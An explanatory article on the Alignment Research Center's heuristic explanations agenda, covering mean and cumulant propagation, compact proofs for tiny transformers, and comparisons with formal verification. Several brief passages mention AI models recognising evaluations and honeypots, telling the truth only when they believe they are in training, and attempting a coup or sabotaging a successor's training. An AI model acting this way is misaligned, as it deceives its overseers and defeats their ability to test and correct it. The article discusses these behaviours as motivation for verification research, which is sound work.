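# Heuristic explanations: verifying neural networks without human comprehension

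## What a heuristic explanation is and what it is for

A heuristic explanation is a formal argument for why a neural network has some property, written so that an algorithm can turn it into a numerical estimate of that property. The property might be the network's average score on a test, or the chance that it produces a dangerous output. Like a mathematical proof, the argument starts from the network's arithmetic, but it uses a best guess wherever certainty is out of reach, and its conclusion can change when someone points out something missing from it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align future machine learning systems with human interests, has developed the idea since 2022. Its researchers want a way to check that an AI system will not behave dangerously in a situation nobody has foreseen, and they doubt that existing methods will be able to do this.

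### Weights, activations and averages

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the calculation proceeds through layers of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a separate fixed number, called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple activation function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −3 that receives the numbers 1 and 1 computes −1 and outputs 0. If it receives 2 and 1, it outputs 1. The values that the neurons produce on a particular input are the network's activations, which change with the input, unlike the weights.

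Even small networks have many weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested their methods on MLPs with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each. Such a network has five 256 by 256 tables of weights, or about 328,000 numbers, and the largest language models have trillions. Wu and colleagues drew their weights at random, as programmers do before training a network. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network performs. Because no person chooses the final values, people don't learn how a network works just by building it.

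An input distribution assigns a probability to each possible input. Wu and colleagues used the standard Gaussian, which draws each input number independently from a bell curve centered on zero. For a chatbot, the distribution would be something like all the messages people might send it, which nobody can write down. The expected value of a network's output is its average over the whole distribution, with more likely inputs counting for more. The probability of an event can also be written as an expected value. Suppose a second program examines a model's answers and outputs 1 for a catastrophic answer and 0 for any other. The expected value of that program's output is the probability of a catastrophe.

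The variance of the output is the average squared distance between an output and the expected value, so it measures how much the outputs scatter. The mean squared error of an estimate is its average squared distance from the true value. If you estimate an expected value by averaging *N* randomly drawn outputs, the mean squared error equals the variance divided by *N*. With a variance of 1, ten thousand samples give a typical error of about 0.01, and a million give about 0.001.

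### Testing, reading and proving

The usual way to find out what a network does is to run it on many random inputs and observe its outputs. This is called random sampling, or Monte Carlo sampling, and it is hard to improve on for common behavior. But if a model does something terrible on one input in a billion, a million tests will almost certainly miss it, and the tester cannot distinguish that model from one that never does it. Capable systems may also recognize a test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a contest in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), partly because a highly intelligent system might not fall for "honey pots," situations that testers stage to tempt it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, writes that he thinks current systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them.

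Another approach, called mechanistic interpretability, is to work out what a network's parts do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* characterizes the field's aim as understanding networks through causal explanations. In one well-known case, analysts of an image network found a neuron that responds to curves, traced its connections back to a simpler curve-detecting neuron in an earlier layer, and concluded from the weights that the later neuron builds on the earlier one. Explanations like this cover only part of the network and rest on unchecked assumptions. In this case, the analysts assumed that no other neuron cancels the early detector's signal. ARC also expects most of the structure in large networks to be too complicated for a person to understand fully.

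Formal proof removes the unchecked assumptions. It can establish for certain, for example, that a network's accuracy is at least some figure, as Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others have shown for a small model. But a proof must allow for every way the network's parts could interact, including ways unrelated to the behavior in question, and assume the worst about each. ARC considers that standard unworkable for large networks.

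### Guessing, with reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes heuristic explanations, which start from a network's weights, as a formal proof does, but meet a less strict standard. The method assumes by default that there is no structure, then produces a best guess based on any structure someone has pointed out (*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, 2024).

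The digits of pi illustrate heuristic reasoning. A sensible estimate is that a tenth of them are 0, though nobody has proved this. It would follow from the normality of pi (roughly, the claim that every string of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence), but mathematicians regard a proof of normality as out of reach. As far as anyone has noticed, nothing about pi favors one digit over another, so one treats the digits as random draws from ten equally likely possibilities. If a mathematician showed that zeros become less frequent after some point, the estimate would have to drop. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible because, unlike a valid proof, it is open to revision when further structure comes to light.

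Each digit of pi is a fixed number that a computer could work out, so the probability here measures what a reasoner with limited computing power should expect, not randomness in the digits. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, compares it to the odds given by a smart gambler who cannot do the full calculation, and who would give an even chance that the trillionth digit of pi is even.

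Someone could also reach a tenth by counting the zeros in the first million digits and extrapolating, but this is sampling again, and it gives no reason for the answer. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) stresses the difference between this and a heuristic argument, which gives a reason why the answer should be right unless some unnoticed structure interferes.

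That proviso matters, as their own example with prime numbers shows. Near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime (ln is the natural logarithm). Suppose someone wants to estimate how many pairs of consecutive numbers below a million are both prime, and knows of no connection between one number being prime and the next being prime. Multiplying the two chances gives roughly 5,200 pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Without that observation, the same reasoning would put the probability of infinitely many such pairs at 1. The probabilities from a heuristic argument therefore express only uncertainty from chance, and leave out the possibility that the whole argument rests on an oversight. Anyone who hopes to certify an AI system this way has to decide how thorough a search for structure must be before the number deserves trust,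 and the heuristic argument itself cannot settle that.

Christiano and colleagues made the idea more precise by comparing it with software that checks proofs. A proof verifier takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns "true," "false" or "don't know." Their heuristic estimator takes a statement or a quantity, along with any number of arguments, including none, and always returns a number. It must accept several arguments at once because no single one is final. If Alice points out a reason to raise the estimate and Bob points out a reason to lower it, the estimator has to weigh both. A proof verifier doesn't have to do this, because one valid proof settles the statement.

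ARC now speaks more often of mechanistic estimates, which are deduced from a network's structure rather than inferred from sampled outputs. The ARC researcher quoted on pi's trillionth digit admits that "mechanistic" has no exact definition, but his working rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule also applies inside the network. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on a hundred test inputs, a mechanistic estimator cannot conclude from this alone that they do so in general.

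### An explanation that no person reads

The conclusion about pi takes one sentence that anyone can follow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that the explanation of a neural network could be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible. ARC accepts this because it does not plan to have people read the explanation. It would write the explanation in a formal language and build an algorithm, called the estimator, that takes the explanation and the network's weights as input and returns the estimate. ARC's researchers call the explanation "advice" in this role. They aim for full understanding by an algorithm, whereas they say nearly all interpretability research seeks partial understanding by humans.

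This removes the need to make explanations simple enough for a person to understand, but it makes the approach depend heavily on the estimator. People already accept computer-checked proofs that are too long to read, but a small program checks those proofs by applying settled rules of logic. ARC does not yet have an estimator for trained networks in general, or an agreed set of rules for it to apply.

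With a working estimator, the plan would be roughly as follows. Researchers would monitor a model's training and record new structure as it appears in the weights. They would turn that record into advice, which the estimator would use to compute a quantity that matters for safety, such as the probability that the model attempts a coup or sabotages the training of its successor. Developers would then continue training to reduce that probability. None of these steps would require an example of the model misbehaving. Christiano also notes that someone who understood why a model answers accurately during training could predict when it would stop. For instance, the model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training.

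### Verifying the network and verifying the explanation

"Verification" can mean two things. One is verifying a property of the network, such as that it gives a catastrophic answer less than once in a trillion inputs. ARC aims to do this, though in a weaker sense of "verify" than a mathematician's. The other is verifying the explanation, which means checking that it describes the network correctly. Checking a proof does both, because a checker that accepts a proof has established the theorem. With heuristic explanations the two are separate, because an estimator could use an explanation without checking it. If it accepted a false claim that pi's digits contain no zeros after the first thousand, its estimate would be badly wrong.

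ARC does not require its estimators to check the advice, for two reasons. First, if an algorithm produces the explanation alongside training, and researchers can show that the resulting estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training, they have their guarantee without inspecting any particular explanation. Second, a training process might try many sets of weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An algorithm that tracked the training could report this but could not give a short proof, because there is no underlying pattern to point to. An estimator that had to work without trusted advice would need more computing time, by a factor equal to the size of the network, which ARC doubts would be practical.

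The argument about luck seems sound. The argument from average accuracy relies on a guarantee that does not exist for networks of practical size. When ARC announced its contest, it acknowledged that good estimation methods are hard to design even for tiny trained networks.

### The program since 2022

The presumption that unconnected quantities are independent predates ARC. Christiano, Neyman and Xu credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in nearly their form. Their 2022 paper left open whether it could be turned into a precise estimator. In 2024 ARC proposed a way to score explanations, called surprise accounting. In 2025 it adopted a more concrete target, which was to estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes this as a shift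 away from an earlier agenda on getting AI systems to report what they know but do not say. Wu and colleagues reached the target in May 2026 for wide MLPs with random weights, though their methods break down as networks get deeper. The contest, with a planned prize pool of at least $100,000, invites outsiders to do better. In August 2026 Christiano announced his return as executive director, with Jacob Hilton staying on as vice president of research, and put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. Christiano had led technical work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he still advises its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. That month ARC's staff page listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano.

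## Choosing between a formal proof and a heuristic explanation

A formal proof gives a guarantee that no later discovery can overturn, while a heuristic explanation gives a best estimate that may be too high or too low. Researchers have tried both on the same kind of tiny network, and the results show how much is lost by requiring certainty.

### A network that finds the largest number

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of tokens (usually pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could output. Its answer is the token with the highest logit. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers on a task called max-of-k, in which the network receives *k* numbers and must output the largest. In their main experiments, *k*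 was 4 and each number was between 0 and 63, which allows 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 networks of roughly 8,300 weights each from different random starting points, and on average these answered correctly on 99.92 percent of inputs.

They then worked out how the networks do it. A transformer contains a step called attention, which sets how much each position in the sequence influences the output. In these networks, attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in its value, so if the input contains 50 and 47, the 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 47. The network then copies the number with the most attention to its output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01 percent of inputs. The order of the numbers barely matters.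 When the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

### From checking every input to proving nothing

Each proof in the paper has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a particular calculation, run on the weights of any network of this design, never returns a number higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that calculation on the actual weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

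Two proofs need no understanding of the network. The first is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs and count the correct answers, and the second is to state that its accuracy is at least 0 percent. The table shows both and the main proofs in between, with results averaged over the 151 networks. Random guessing would score 1.6 percent.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
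|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Sub-cubic, both simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest bound on attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |
| The same, with simplified direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |
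| No calculation | 0 | 0% |

The direct path is the route by which the last number in the sequence affects the output without going through attention.

The cubic proof saves work by grouping inputs. For example, it replaces the sequence 12, 50, 31, 20, whose largest number is 50, with simpler sequences that keep the 50 and the final 20 and fill the other places with copies of a single number, such as 12, 50, 12, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20. Because of how attention works mathematically, if the network answers 50 on all the simpler sequences, it must also answer 50 on the original. The proof also assumes that the numbers always come in the order that is worst for the network. It then has to check only combinations of three numbers, whose count scales with the cube of 64 instead of the fourth power. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than checking every input, but lowers the guaranteed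 accuracy by 4.6 percentage points.

Sub-cubic proofs cannot go through every combination of three numbers. They find the worst case for different parts of the calculation separately and add the results, which can produce a worst case that never happens. Suppose parts A and B both depend on a number *y*, which is either 1 or 2. When *y* is 1, A contributes 0 and B contributes 10. When *y* is 2, A contributes 10 and B contributes 0. The total is always 10, but adding the separate minimums gives 0, as if *y* could be 1 and 2 at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average of B for each value of *y* into A before taking minimums. In this example, the correction recovers the 10. Without the correction, their basic sub-cubic guarantee drops from 70.2 to 34.9 percent.

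The proofs in the lower half of the table are no shorter than the basic sub-cubic proof. Their simplifications reduce the computation needed for the attention scores or the direct path, but the rest of the calculation takes as much as before, so the total would grow just as fast on larger networks. Gross and colleagues could do little to shorten the part that covers copying. The same team's slides, in Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), list it as a puzzle that using more structure does not always give a better bound.

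### Why a shorter proof reflects more insight

A proof can skip an input only if it gives a reason why the network's answer there follows from something already checked, and that reason is a fact about how the network works. Gross and colleagues measured how much a proof explains by counting the numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behavior in full. Checking every input leaves about a billion such numbers, because each of the 16.8 million inputs has 64 logits. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000.

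They also found that accurate insight helps more than inaccurate insight. Several sub-cubic proofs replace the table of attention scores with a simplified one in which a number's score depends only on its size. In networks where this simplification fit better, proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees. Even for the type of proof where this pattern was clearest, the fit accounted for only about 40 percent of the variation between networks. They also acknowledge that the proofs taught them nothing substantially new about the networks, which they had already understood by other means.

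### Why the guarantee weakens

The simplified table of attention scores is slightly wrong, so a proof has to put an upper bound on the effect of the error. The full table is the product of several smaller tables of weights, and the Topos Institute slides show that the bound grows quickly when fewer of them are multiplied out. Multiplying out all of them shows that the error can change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most about 1.8. Multiplying out only some of them gives a bound of about 5.7. Treating every table separately, and assuming their errors combine as badly as possible, gives about 97. The actual error is the same in each case, but with a bound of 97 the proof can guarantee almost nothing about accuracy.

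Small errors can add up to a large one. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 all have the same sign, they total 100. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 1. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors are unrelated. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, human-readable reason why errors don't build up from one layer to the next. The slides list the bound's exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem.

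The Alignment Research Center sees this as part of a more general difficulty in proving that something lacks structure. For example, the Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. An informal argument that treats the steps as random predicts that the numbers shrink over time, but nobody has proved the conjecture, and mathematicians know that natural generalizations of the problem are undecidable. Similarly, the outputs of cryptographic hash functions look random, but proving that they have no exploitable pattern is considered out of reach.

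The curve detectors mentioned earlier are an example of this inside a network. The late detector takes input from a five-by-five patch of positions in the earlier layer, so 25 weights connect it to the early curve detector. Other neurons feed into the late detector too, and one of them might be an "anti-early curve detector," which responds to the same curves and cancels the signal. A formal proof would have to rule this out by checking or bounding every neuron that feeds the late detector, including those that have nothing to do with curves. In a heuristic explanation, the default assumption is that there is no such neuron unless someone points one out.

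### Estimating the errors instead of bounding them

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied this approach to a max-of-k transformer. The network took ten different numbers from a range of 64, which allows about 550 quadrillion inputs, too many to check one by one. Wu estimated its soft accuracy, the average probability it gives to the correct answer.

For each of the 64 possible correct answers, the estimator computes the distribution of attention scores over all inputs with that answer. It stores each distribution as ten numbers, the average of each tenth of the values. To combine two distributions, it assumes they are independent, combines all 100 pairs of stored values, sorts the results and averages them in ten equal groups.

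Some of these independence assumptions are false. The estimator treats the attention scores of the nine smaller numbers as unrelated, although the numbers must all be different. It also treats a number's share of attention as unrelated to its effect on the output once copied, although both depend on which number it is. A proof would have to bound the worst-case effect of these dependencies, while Wu's estimator ignores them. The calculation took about three seconds on his computer.

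The estimate for the trained network was 99.992 percent, and its measured soft accuracy was 99.990 percent. The cubic proof, which Wu's analysis roughly follows, guaranteed 95.3 percent for networks with a true accuracy of 99.92 percent. The comparison is not exact, because Wu used longer inputs, a different measure of accuracy and a single network. But the gap is large and supports ARC's view that estimating errors loses much less than bounding them.

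A near-perfect network is also an easy test, because an estimator biased toward high answers would do well on it. Wu therefore made 100 damaged copies by adding random noise to every weight, and measured each copy's soft accuracy on 10,000 sampled inputs. His estimates followed the measured values but were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Overestimating accuracy is the wrong direction of error for safety purposes, and a valid lower bound can never do it. Storing the distributions in more detail consistently lowered the estimates, so they also depend on the level of detail the user chooses. Wu also suspected that his argument would do badly under surprise accounting, ARC's method for scoring explanations.

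### Proofs for other small networks

Two later papers extended compact proofs (proofs shorter than a check of every input) to networks with a layer of ordinary neurons, which the max-of-k transformers lack. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. They found that the layer's 512 neurons approximate the area under a curve as a sum of rectangles, one per neuron. From this they derived a limit on the layer's error without running it on every input. A relative error of 1 or more would make the explanation uninformative.

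In the main network, the proven limits on the error were between 0.48 and 0.70 for the four groups of neurons examined, while the true errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Part of this gap arises because too much area in one part of the curve partly cancels too little in the part next to it, and the researchers could not find an efficient way to include this cancellation in the proof.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to take two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects and output the single permutation that results from doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations. The researchers turned their explanation of how the networks do this into a program that builds an idealized network, checks it, and calculates a limit on how far the real network can differ from it. The program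 guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, but for about half the guarantee was 0 percent. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to check every input.

When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many of them did not work as the explanation claimed. They also tested an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, which gave a guarantee of 0 percent every time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method more generally, so that researchers find an explanation by any means and then convert it into a guarantee to see how accurate and simple it is. But a poor guarantee is weaker evidence than a good one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues point out that the earlier explanation contained true observations, which someone might have turned into a better proof.

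### How far proof can reach

In the main experiments of all three papers on compact proofs, the networks were small enough for a computer to check every input. The layer of neurons in the modular addition transformers has about 131,000 weights, compared with trillions in the largest language models. Other formal verification tools handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove something narrower. Gross and colleagues note that most of these tools check local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input cannot change the answer. Proving that a chatbot is locally robust around a thousand tested messages would not guarantee how it responds to other messages.

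Some researchers still think proof is the right goal. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others have argued for an approach called guaranteed safe AI, in which developers write a mathematical model of the world and a specification of acceptable outcomes, then produce a certificate that the AI system meets the specification within that model. The strongest argument for this approach is that a certificate does not require trust in whoever made it. A developer's rivals could check it, and even an AI system that might be deceptive could help write it, because a false proof would fail the check. The Topos Institute slides make the related argument that if much more capable AI arrived soon, people would need a trustworthy way to have machines find explanations, and formal proofs offer the highest standard of trust.

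The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that the notion of proof is too strict for large networks. If a network behaves well because thousands of small interactions happen to cancel, there may be no short proof, in which case a better proof-writing system would not help. The compact-proofs results fit this argument, though they come from toy networks and ARC funded the project. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest moving from worst-case limits to typical-case heuristic estimates.

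Supporters of guaranteed safe AI could avoid much of ARC's objection to proof by leaving the large network unverified, asking it to write a smaller program, and proving that the program is safe. Programmers can design software to be easy to verify, while nobody designs the weights of a trained network that way. However, much of what people want from AI, such as honest advice, has no formal specification to check a program against.

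### When each is the better choice

Proof is better when the network or component is small, the property has an exact definition and the resulting bound is tight enough to use. It is also safer when the explanation comes from an untrusted source. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues required their program to give a valid bound whatever explanation it received, so a false explanation could only weaken the guarantee. A heuristic estimator has no such protection if it accepts false advice.

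A heuristic explanation makes more sense when the worst-case errors are so large that a proof guarantees nothing useful, as seems likely for any large network. The user then needs other evidence that the estimate is accurate. Random sampling can provide it for common behavior, as it did for Wu's 100 damaged networks, but not for very rare behavior. Neither proofs nor heuristic explanations have yet shown the precision that safety would require for such rare behavior. The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs without a guarantee, and even Wu's best estimate was off by 2 in 100,000, far too coarse to detect a failure that happens once in a billion inputs.

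Both methods also depend on someone finding the structure in the network first. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center describe three networks they studied from *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each. They fully understand only the smallest of the three.

An argument can also combine proof and heuristic estimation. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes constructive proofs as a special case of the reasoning behind heuristic estimates, in which every step is logically sound. Researchers could therefore prove the steps where the bounds stay tight and estimate the rest. The result would still be an estimate, because a single unproven step removes the guarantee.

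## Computing an average from the weights by presuming independence

Gabriel Wu's estimator for the max-of-k transformer treated the attention scores of the nine smaller numbers as unrelated, although they were slightly related. Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence, and ARC's main method for estimating a network's average output applies it at every layer. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs, uses the weights to approximate the distribution of each layer's activations in turn, and ends with an estimate of the average output. It does not run the network on any inputs.

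### The default guess

Suppose two quantities, *X* and *Y*, both vary with a random input, and write E[X] for the average of *X*. The average of their product, E[XY], depends on whether *X* tends to be large when *Y* is large. Under the presumption of independence, someone who knows nothing about this relationship uses E[X] times E[Y] as a provisional estimate. Christiano and colleagues think this choice is almost inevitable for anyone who must give a number, because there is no reason to guess that *X* and *Y* move together rather than in opposite directions.

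The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Treating "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as unrelated gives about 5,200 pairs below a million, the same as for consecutive numbers. Accounting for even numbers reduces the estimate for consecutive numbers to almost zero, since one of the two is always even, but it raises the estimate for twin primes, because if *x* is odd then *x* + 2 is too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 then lowers the twin prime estimate, because if *x* is not a multiple of 3, the chance that *x* + 2 is a multiple of 3 rises from a third to a half. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent, and nobody has proved that there are no others.

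Presuming independence can also miss a rare case that matters. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls that start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one meter per second in a random direction. Describing the table fully takes 60 numbers, four for each ball. If one treats the balls as independent, a distribution over four numbers is enough, and it shows that after 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either half. But if every ball happens to start out moving almost straight up and down the left half, the balls may never collide or cross over. After a long enough time, this unlikely start accounts for most of the remaining bias toward the left, and the simplified calculation leaves it out.

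### Tracking only the averages

Each layer of an MLP forms weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and then applies the activation function. The average of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the averages, however the neurons are related, so the first step is exact. The activation function is harder, because the average of ReLU(*Z*) depends on the whole distribution of *Z*. A sum of many small, unrelated contributions has a distribution close to a Gaussian, so the method treats *Z* as Gaussian with some mean μ and standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance). The average of ReLU(*Z*) is then

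μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

Mean propagation is Christiano and colleagues' name for a method that tracks only averages. Their original version handles calculations made of additions and multiplications. When *z* is a standard Gaussian, it gives 0 as the average of *z*² because it multiplies the average of *z* by itself, but the true average is 1. The version that Wu and colleagues use for MLPs therefore also tracks a single variance for each layer, averaged over its neurons. It computes σ for each neuron in the next layer from this variance and the squares of the weights.

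Mean propagation and its refinements take the weights of one particular network and average over its inputs, whereas most theoretical work on wide networks with random weights fixes the input and averages over the weights the network might have had.

### Two neurons that read the same number

Let *x* follow a standard Gaussian, and consider two neurons, *A* = ReLU(*x*) and *B* = ReLU(−*x*). For any *x*, at least one of them is 0, so their product is always 0. This cannot be inferred from their averages alone. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the formula above gives an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, for each neuron. If we presume independence, we multiply these averages and estimate the average of the product as 1/(2π), or about 0.159.

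Now someone points out that both neurons read *x*. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance between the two neurons' inputs, *x* and −*x*, is −1. To get the covariance between their outputs, one rewrites the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a sequence that begins 1, *z*, *z*² − 1, *z*³ − 3*z*. If *z* is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different polynomials in the sequence averages to 0. Writing Heₖ for the polynomial of degree *k*, the Hermite series of an activation function *f*, for an input *Y* with mean μ and standard deviation σ, is

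f(z) = Σ (1/k!) cₖ σᵏ Heₖ((z − μ)/σ), where cₖ = E[f(Y) Heₖ((Y − μ)/σ)] / σᵏ

The sum runs over *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The coefficient c₀ is the average of *f*(*Y*), c₁ is the average slope of *f*, and later coefficients measure its curvature in finer detail. If neurons *i* and *j* have inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ that are jointly Gaussian, the covariance of their outputs is

Cov(f(Zᵢ), f(Zⱼ)) = Σ (1/k!) cₖ(i) cₖ(j) Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)ᵏ

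with the sum now starting at *k* = 1. Each degree contributes one term because products of different degrees average to 0. For *A* and *B*, both sets of coefficients are those of ReLU under a standard Gaussian, and the covariance of the inputs is −1. The table adds the terms one at a time.

| Degree *k* | ReLU coefficient cₖ | Term added | Estimate of the average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 0.399 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
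| 1 | 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.091 |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.080 | −0.011 |
| 4 | −0.399 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
| 6 | 1.197 | 0.002 | −0.003 |

Odd degrees above 1 have a coefficient of 0. The remaining terms are all positive and keep shrinking, and the estimate approaches the true value of 0.

The example shows what it means for an estimate to be defeasible. If *B* had read a second, unrelated Gaussian number, each neuron would still have averaged 0.399 and the estimate of 0.159 would have been exactly right, so the averages alone could not reveal the error. The new observation left the averages unchanged and overturned only the presumption that the two neurons were unrelated.

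How much a true observation improves the estimate also depends on how fully its consequences are worked out. After one correction the estimate is −0.091, although the product is never negative. Stopping early matters much less in a wide network with random weights, because the inputs to two different neurons usually have a covariance of around 1/√*n*, where *n* is the width, or number of neurons per layer. At a width of 256 this is 1/16, which makes the first term of the series 0.0156 and the second 0.0003. Wu and colleagues therefore keep only the first term for pairs of different neurons when they track nothing beyond covariances.

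### What covariances leave out

The covariance matters even when the average product isn't needed, because it affects the next layer. Suppose a later neuron adds *A* and *B*, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Since *A* + *B* is the absolute value of *x*, the neuron's input is |*x*| − 1, which has a mean of −0.202. *A* and *B* each have a variance of 0.341. If they were independent, their sum would have a variance of 0.682, and the formula for the average of a ReLU would give 0.238. Adding twice the true covariance of −0.159 lowers the variance to 0.363 and the estimate to 0.153, which is closer to the correct answer of 0.167.

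The estimate is still off because |*x*| − 1 does not have a Gaussian distribution. It cannot fall below −1, and it has a long tail to the right. The third cumulant, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean, measures this lopsidedness. For |*x*| it is 0.218. Adding 0.218 × c₃/6 to the estimate, with c₃ calculated for this neuron's mean and variance, gives 0.165.

Means and covariances are also cumulants, of the first and second order. The partition formula defines cumulants of every order. A partition of a set is a way of dividing it into groups, and the formula is

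E[X₁X₂⋯Xₖ] = Σ Π κ(S)

Here the sum runs over every partition of the *k* variables, the product runs over the groups *S* in that partition, and κ(*S*) is the cumulant of the variables in the group. Three variables have five partitions, so

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y) E[Z] + Cov(X, Z) E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z) E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z)

The third-order cumulant is the average minus the other terms in this equation, so it is the part of the average that means and covariances don't account for. If some of the variables are independent of the rest, any cumulant that includes variables from both groups is 0. For a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant above the second order is 0.

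This suggests a more general default of setting a cumulant to 0 until someone points out that it is not. For pairs, this is the presumption of independence again, and for triples and larger groups it amounts to treating the activations as jointly Gaussian. Christiano and colleagues' simplest argument for the Gaussian is that it has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same means and covariances, so it adds the fewest assumptions. They consider it better than nothing but do not think it is the right default in general.

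### The two updates

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, carries cumulants up to some chosen order through the network. A multiplication by weights is again exact. If the activations *X* feed into sums *Z* through the weights *W*, the third-order cumulants change as follows:

κ(Z[i], Z[j], Z[k]) = Σ W[i,a] W[j,b] W[k,c] κ(X[a], X[b], X[c])

The sum runs over all neurons *a*, *b* and *c* in the earlier layer. Cumulants of other orders follow the same rule, with one factor of *W* for each index. Order one gives the rule for means, and order two gives the calculation that produced 0.363 above. For cumulants of order *r*, a computer can multiply in the weights one index at a time, which takes about *n*ʳ⁺¹ operations.

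At an activation function, the covariance series generalizes to what Wu and colleagues call a diagram summation formula. To find the cumulant linking several neurons' outputs, one assigns each neuron a degree from its Hermite series and gives it that many slots. One then divides all the slots into groups that together connect every neuron, and multiplies the cumulants of the groups by the Hermite coefficients and by 1/*k*! for each neuron of degree *k*. The cumulant of the outputs is the sum of these products over all degrees and all such groupings. In the covariance series, for example, each of the *k* slots of one neuron pairs with a slot of the other, and the *k*! ways to pair them cancel one of the two factors of 1/*k*!.

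The formula leaves out any group made up of one or two slots of a single neuron, because these stand for the neuron's own mean and variance, which the Hermite coefficients already include. Including them in the coefficients is the main advantage over a Taylor series. A neuron's mean and variance do not shrink as the network gets wider, so a Taylor series has infinitely many terms of similar importance, and cutting it off at any point leaves an error that extra width does not reduce. This problem affects even smooth activation functions, while ReLU has the further problem that it has no Taylor series at 0, where it has a corner.

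### How much to track

Wu and colleagues call the highest order they track *K*. They prove that for random weights and polynomial activation functions, with the number of layers fixed, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ or faster as the width *n* grows. They choose the smallest *K* that meets a given target error, since each further order multiplies the number of operations by roughly the width. The table uses the leading terms of their operation counts for a ReLU network of width 256 with four hidden layers. Running this network once takes about 0.7 million operations.

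| Highest order *K* | Entries in the largest table | Operations, basic version | Operations, factorized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 million | same |
| 2 | 66,000 | 480 million | same |
| 3 | 17 million | 57 billion | 11 billion |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 9 trillion | 2 trillion |

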